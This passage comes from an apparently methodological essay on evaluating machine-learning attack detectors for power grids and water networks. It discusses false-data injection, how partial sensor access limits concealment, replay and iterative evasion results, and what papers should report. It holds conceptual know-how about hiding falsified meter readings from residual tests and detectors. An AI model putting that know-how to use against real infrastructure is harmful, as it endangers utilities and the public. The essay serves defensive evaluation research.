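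The same assumption gives a grid attacker much less control over a detector's input. A network detector analyzes the intruder's own traffic, so any foothold gives the intruder some control over that input, but a foothold on a utility's office computer gives no control over meter readings. A grid paper that assumes an attacker can rewrite hundreds of readings therefore assumes far more than a breach.

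Researchers can also defend the omission as a division of labour, since an expert in state estimation may know little about breaking into networks, which other specialists study. This defence works if the two kinds of result can be combined. For example, a network specialist might find that an intruder at one substation can reach four others. If a machine-learning paper describes the attacker's access only as "30% of sensors", nobody can tell whether those five substations would be enough for the attack. A paper that leaves out the intrusion should therefore still specify the access that the attacker gains from it.

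Another defence is that the frameworks record past attacks, so a new kind of attack may not have an ATT&CK entry yet. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a missing entry as proof that an attack is impossible. Critics who insisted on a precedent would have dismissed an intrusion through a grid operator's private cellular network until it happened in Poland. But even a completely new attack can't falsify a reading without reaching some point where the reading is stored or passes through, so the need for access doesn't depend on the historical record.

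### Absolute risk and comparison

Invented probabilities can show how a claim about risk differs from a comparison. Suppose an intruder has a 0.3 chance of getting into a utility, then a 0.3 chance of reaching the operational network, then a 0.2 chance of building a tool that works there. The false readings then evade the model with a probability of 0.95. Each figure is conditional on success in the earlier steps, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

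0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.017.

Treating the evasion rate as the risk would overestimate the risk more than fiftyfold. Even the lower figure may be concerning, because ten independent campaigns with these odds would have about a 16% chance of at least one success.

Suppose a second model uses the same inputs, but the false readings evade it with a probability of only 0.60. The overall chance is then about 0.011. The first three factors are the same for both models, so attacks on the first model succeed about 1.6 times as often whether or not those factors are included. A paper can therefore rank two such models correctly without considering the intrusion.

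The size of the benefit depends on the earlier stages. Replacing the first model with the second would lower the overall chance by about 0.6 percentage points, although the evasion rates differ by 35 points. Halving the intruder's chance of reaching the operational network would lower it by about 0.9 points. A utility that can fund only one of these measures would need the figures omitted from the machine-learning paper to choose between them.

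The ranking can also change if the models get their data from different places. If the second model used weather data from an outside supplier, the intruder would not have to reach the operational network. The chance of success would then be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.036, about twice the chance against the first model, despite the lower evasion rate.

A complete risk estimate would also include the chance that an intruder would choose this attack. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker who has taken over a detection system has more direct ways to reach their goals than deceiving it. Similarly, an intruder who has taken over a control-centre server might open circuit breakers instead, as intruders did in Ukraine. Falsifying a model's inputs makes more sense for an attacker who wants to hide another action or influence operators without revealing the intrusion.

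### Partial access on the toy grid

The earlier stages also matter to a comparison when they determine which readings the attacker can change. On the toy grid, where H = (1, 1, 2), an attacker who controls all three meters can shift the estimate by any amount without affecting the residual. Suppose the attacker controls only the first two and adds 0.05 to each. The readings become (0.15, 0.15, 0.20), and the estimate is

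(0.15 + 0.15 + 0.40)/6 ≈ 0.117.

The estimate has moved by only a third of the intended 0.05, and the length of the residual has risen from zero to 0.058. The same happens when an attacker loses control of the third meter partway through.

Even with better numbers, the attacker could not inject false data without changing the residual. An injection leaves the residual unchanged only if it has the form Hc = (c, c, 2c). The attacker can't alter the third meter, so 2c must be zero, which makes the whole injection zero.

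In a larger grid with m meters and n unknowns, a hidden injection can't change the reading of any meter the attacker doesn't control, so each of those meters adds one equation that c must satisfy. If there are fewer than n of them, a non-zero c always exists, so an attacker who controls at least m − n + 1 meters can always hide an injection. Whether an attacker with fewer meters can do so depends on which meters they control.

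An attacker who can't hide an injection completely can still keep it small enough to avoid the alarm. If the meters have no error and the alarm threshold is 0.02, the limits on the toy grid are:

| Meters the attacker controls | Largest shift in the estimate without an alarm |
|---|---|
| First | 0.0037 |
| First and second | 0.0058 |
| Third | 0.0115 |
| First and third | 0.0183 |
| All three | No limit |

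The third meter alone allows twice the shift that the other two allow together, because its reading has more influence on the estimate. "One meter in three" could therefore describe a limit of 0.0037 or 0.0115. The estimator, the test and the attacker's skill are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from which meters the attacker can access.

### An experiment on water systems

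*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect on attack detectors for water networks. The main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal sensor readings. The detector raises an alarm if its reproduction differs too much from the readings it receives. In the experiments, the attacker has already disturbed the water system and falsifies readings to hide the disturbance.

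The evaluation compared three ways of hiding a disturbance from the detector. A replay attack sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. An iterative attack uses full knowledge of the detector to try different values until the detector's error is small enough. A learned attack trains a neural network on normal readings, without using the detector. The table gives the share of disturbed periods that the detector caught in a simulated network with 43 sensors. Without concealment, the share was 0.60.

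| Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 35 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Those connected to one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Replay hides the disturbance completely when the attacker controls every sensor. When the attacker controls only 25, replay makes the disturbance easier to detect than if the attacker had hidden nothing, because readings from another day disagree with the genuine ones. Replay would therefore rank as the most dangerous of the three methods in a test with full access, but last in a test with 25 sensors. Erba and colleagues found that replay also fails with limited access against two other kinds of neural network.

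The results for partial access would also help a defender decide what to protect. Securing eight of the 43 sensors made replay counterproductive but barely affected the iterative attack. A test in which the attacker controls everything can't measure the effect of securing those eight sensors.

As on the toy grid, the number of sensors isn't a reliable measure of access. Replay worked much better with the sensors on a single PLC than with 35 sensors chosen to favour the attacker, perhaps because one controller's sensors measure the same part of the network, so their old readings are consistent with each other.

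Limiting an attacker's access to sensors doesn't always protect a model. On data from a real water testbed with 82 sensors, the iterative attack reduced the detector's success from 0.68 to 0.12 with access to only four of them. Erba and colleagues had selected the sensors that unrestricted attacks changed most often, so an intruder with access to four arbitrary sensors would probably do worse.

Water networks and power grids differ too much for these numbers to apply to grid models. But the explanation for the failed replays should still apply, because physical laws also relate grid measurements to one another.

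### Grid experiments that vary access

Islam and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 300-bus model grid with sensors at 87 buses. They tested eight attack methods against ten learned detectors and conventional residual tests. Besides evasion, they measured how far an attack distorted the operators' picture of demand. They added up the errors in estimated demand at all the buses and divided the sum by the total demand. The results for their own method were:

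| Sensors the attacker controls | Average evasion of the learned detectors | Distortion of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (10%) | 82.35% | 16.14% |
| 26 (30%) | 87.88% | 19.73% |
| 52 (60%) | 88.56% | 22.83% |
| 87 (100%) | 78.31% | 30.55% |

This attack keeps most of its effect under limited access, so the conclusion that the detectors are vulnerable to it does not depend on full access. RL-iGAN, one of the rival methods, needed full access because it generates a complete set of plausible readings without using the current ones. Its false readings passed the chi-squared residual test 95.80% of the time with all 87 sensors, but never with 10, 30 or 60% of them.

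The comparison between the two attacks depends on the level of access. Islam and colleagues multiplied distortion by evasion to get a combined score. At full access, their method scored 23.93% and RL-iGAN scored 22.40%. At the other access levels, RL-iGAN's score was negligible.

Access also affected the comparison between detectors. At full access, a detector that follows sequences of readings missed 86.0% of the new attacks, and one that uses the layout of the grid missed 79.0%. At 10% access, the first missed 85.2% and the second missed 87.4%. The gap at 10% is small compared with the variation between runs, so the ranking may not have reversed. But testing only at full access would show an advantage for the layout-based detector that is absent at 10%.

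Islam and colleagues kept the grid and its sensors fixed and enlarged a single set of compromised sensors step by step. This isolates the effect of compromising more sensors, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on which ones the attacker compromises. They also didn't simulate how operators would respond to the distorted picture.

Attackers with a different kind of access may not need to write any values. In *AdaptoNet*, blocking measurements and tripping a line can reduce the performance of attack detectors by more than 86%, because the blocked region contains the most informative readings. An evaluation that models only attackers who alter values would miss this weakness, however much access it gave them.

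### Full access as a worst case

Researchers still have good reasons to test against an attacker who controls everything. A utility may use a model for years, and intruders may improve in that time, so the test should not depend on what they can do today. Full access also seems to cover every lesser case. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* notes that an attacker with fewer channels, under the same limit on each change, chooses from a subset of the changes available with full access. A model that withstands the best attack from the full set will also withstand any attack from the subset.

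This argument is correct for the best possible attack, but experiments test particular attacks. Islam and colleagues' method evaded more detectors with 52 sensors than with 87. An attacker with access to all 87 could have left 35 alone and got the better result. The figure for full access therefore isn't the worst case, even for that method, and reporting only that figure would have underestimated the method's evasion rate by about ten percentage points.

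To find the true worst case, researchers would also have to choose the most harmful access for the attacker. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* marks each measurement as accessible or not and caps the number of accessible ones. Optimising both the choice of measurements and the false values was too complex on a 118-bus grid, so the researchers fixed the accessible measurements beforehand. They correctly call the resulting harm a lower bound on the worst case, since an attacker with access to the same number of better-placed measurements might do more.

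Assuming full access can also hide differences between designs. In the linear model, an attacker who controls every meter can always pass the residual test. Two meter layouts would therefore look equally weak to a utility choosing between them, even if one would stop an attacker who controls only a few meters from hiding an injection.

Worst-case tests can be useful even when the attack is unlikely. Anthi and colleagues assumed an attacker with the full training data, so they didn't have to simulate a break-in to produce the altered samples. They then retrained their detectors with some of those samples, and the detectors performed better afterwards. This doesn't show whether retraining would help against an attacker with less access.

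### Time

Most evaluations report how often a model misses a single altered input. An attacker who wants to deceive operators for a day has to succeed many times in a row. Islam and colleagues used hourly data, and their attack evaded the detectors in 84% of the hours on average. If the hours were independent, the chance of evading a detector for 24 consecutive hours would be less than 2%.

The real chance is probably higher, because an attack that evades detection in one hour is likely to evade it in the next. The detectors also raised false alarms in about 5% of normal hours, so operators might ignore a single alarm. An average evasion rate doesn't show how much either factor matters. Researchers could use their existing results to report the longest period the attack went undetected.

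The attacker also has to calculate the false values before the next readings arrive. In the water experiments, the testbed data arrived every second. The iterative attack took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, so some values would probably have come too late. The learned attack took about 0.005 seconds, but an offline test doesn't show this advantage because it has no deadline.

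### Knowledge and queries

How much an attacker gains from knowing the model can depend on how many readings they control. In the simulated water network, the iterative attack had full knowledge of the detector but did no better than the learned attack when both controlled all 43 sensors. When they controlled 25 sensors, the detector caught 16% of the disturbed periods under the iterative attack and 37% under the learned one. Researchers who varied the attacker's knowledge only with all sensors under attack might conclude that keeping the model secret is pointless.

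Erba and colleagues also limited what the attacker could observe. When the learned attack could read only the sensors on the PLC it controlled, instead of all the sensors, the detector's success rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.39. When the attack could read all the sensors but was trained on only 5% of the normal data, the detector's success rose from 0.14 to 0.22. For the testbed, they report two conflicting figures for the same reduction in data, 0.24 and 0.50, so it is unclear how much the reduction would weaken the attack there.

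*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* used grid data to test attackers with different levels of knowledge about the detector. The researchers used a substitute model to calculate changes to the data that obey the physics of power flow, then tried them on decision-tree detectors. With changes of up to 0.5 standard deviations, the attacks did not carry over to these detectors. With a limit of 0.1, they kept between a fifth and a third of their effect. An attacker with full knowledge of the target could still defeat both a quantum classifier and a neural network. Some of these attacks therefore worked only with access to the model.

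An attacker who doesn't know the grid's parameters can sometimes use past measurements instead. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the residual test geometrically. The sets of readings that the grid could physically produce form a curved surface, and the test measures how far the readings it receives are from that surface. False readings that stay on the surface pass, whether the attacker calculated them from the grid's real parameters or learned the surface from past measurements.

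A neural network that learns the surface may reproduce every valid reading perfectly and still output an impossible one when the attacker shifts its internal values slightly. Xiao and Weng give the example of a reading that equals x², which the network could output as a negative number. They therefore build the general form of the power-flow equations into the network. Their attacker doesn't need the utility's grid model but does need its past measurements. They suggest that this data could leak because utilities increasingly send it to outside companies for analysis. This could explain where the attacker gets the data, but not how the attacker would later change live readings.

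An attacker who queries a model has to see its answers, and Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways to do this:

- watching whether an automatic defence blocks the traffic
- getting into the detector's logs or console
- buying the same product and testing it in private

An attacker often could not buy a copy of a grid model, because a detector that a utility trains on its own data is not for sale. *HKD-ACPA* states that most existing attack methods assume the attacker either has full knowledge of the model or can query it live repeatedly.

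Apruzzese and colleagues ran no experiments but compare the results of earlier studies with very different attackers. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attacker knew only some of the features, and detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. Wu and colleagues let the attacker make queries, and with dozens of them the attack evaded detection in almost 80% of cases. Li and colleagues gave the attacker read and write access to the training data, and the detectors' accuracy fell from over 95% to nearly 50%.

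These studies show that an attacker with little knowledge can considerably reduce a detector's performance. Because they used different detectors and data, the differences between their results don't measure the effect of access. Measuring the effect of a constraint requires running the same attack on the same model with and without it, as Erba and colleagues did.

### What a grid evaluation should report

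Besides feasibility and the attacker's knowledge, Zhang and colleagues list impact and timing as topics for future research. The experiments above suggest how researchers could report on all four without simulating an intrusion:

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The kind of claim: a weakness, a comparison or a risk | Comparison of two detectors |
| Which readings the attacker can see and change, at how many sites, and where in the grid's systems | All 24 readings from three substations, changed at the RTUs |
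| Results at several levels of access, including a single site | One, three and ten substations, then all 60 |
| How long the attack lasts and how quickly the attacker must react | 60 consecutive cycles of 60 seconds; longest undetected run, 14 cycles |
| What the attacker knows about the grid and the model, and where the knowledge comes from | One month of past readings from the same substations; no queries |
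| Which of the utility's other checks were running | Residual test on; no contingency analysis or human operator |

For each level of access, researchers should try several sets of sites. The most harmful set gives an estimate of the worst case, and random sets show what an intruder who takes whatever is available might achieve.

The last row matters because a model rarely works alone. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, the chi-squared test flagged every input that the researchers had altered without regard to physics, including those with only random noise. The paper's main experiments used such alterations, so they tested the detectors without a protection that the utility would already have. Islam and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave detectors features that check for physical consistency. One attack evaded a standard graph-based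 detector about 90% of the time, but it evaded the version with these features only about 12% of the time.

Most of this takes little work for researchers who already have a data set and an attack program. They can prevent the program from changing certain columns and run it again, which takes computer time but no knowledge of firewalls or malware. They may need to adapt the program first, because an attack designed for full access can fail badly with less, as replay did, and that failure is weak evidence of what a better attack could achieve.

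Beyond what the table covers, a claim about risk needs a sourced estimate for each earlier stage, with a range wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows about intrusions that never became public. Researchers who can't provide these estimates can still report a weakness or a comparison if they say which level of access it applies to.
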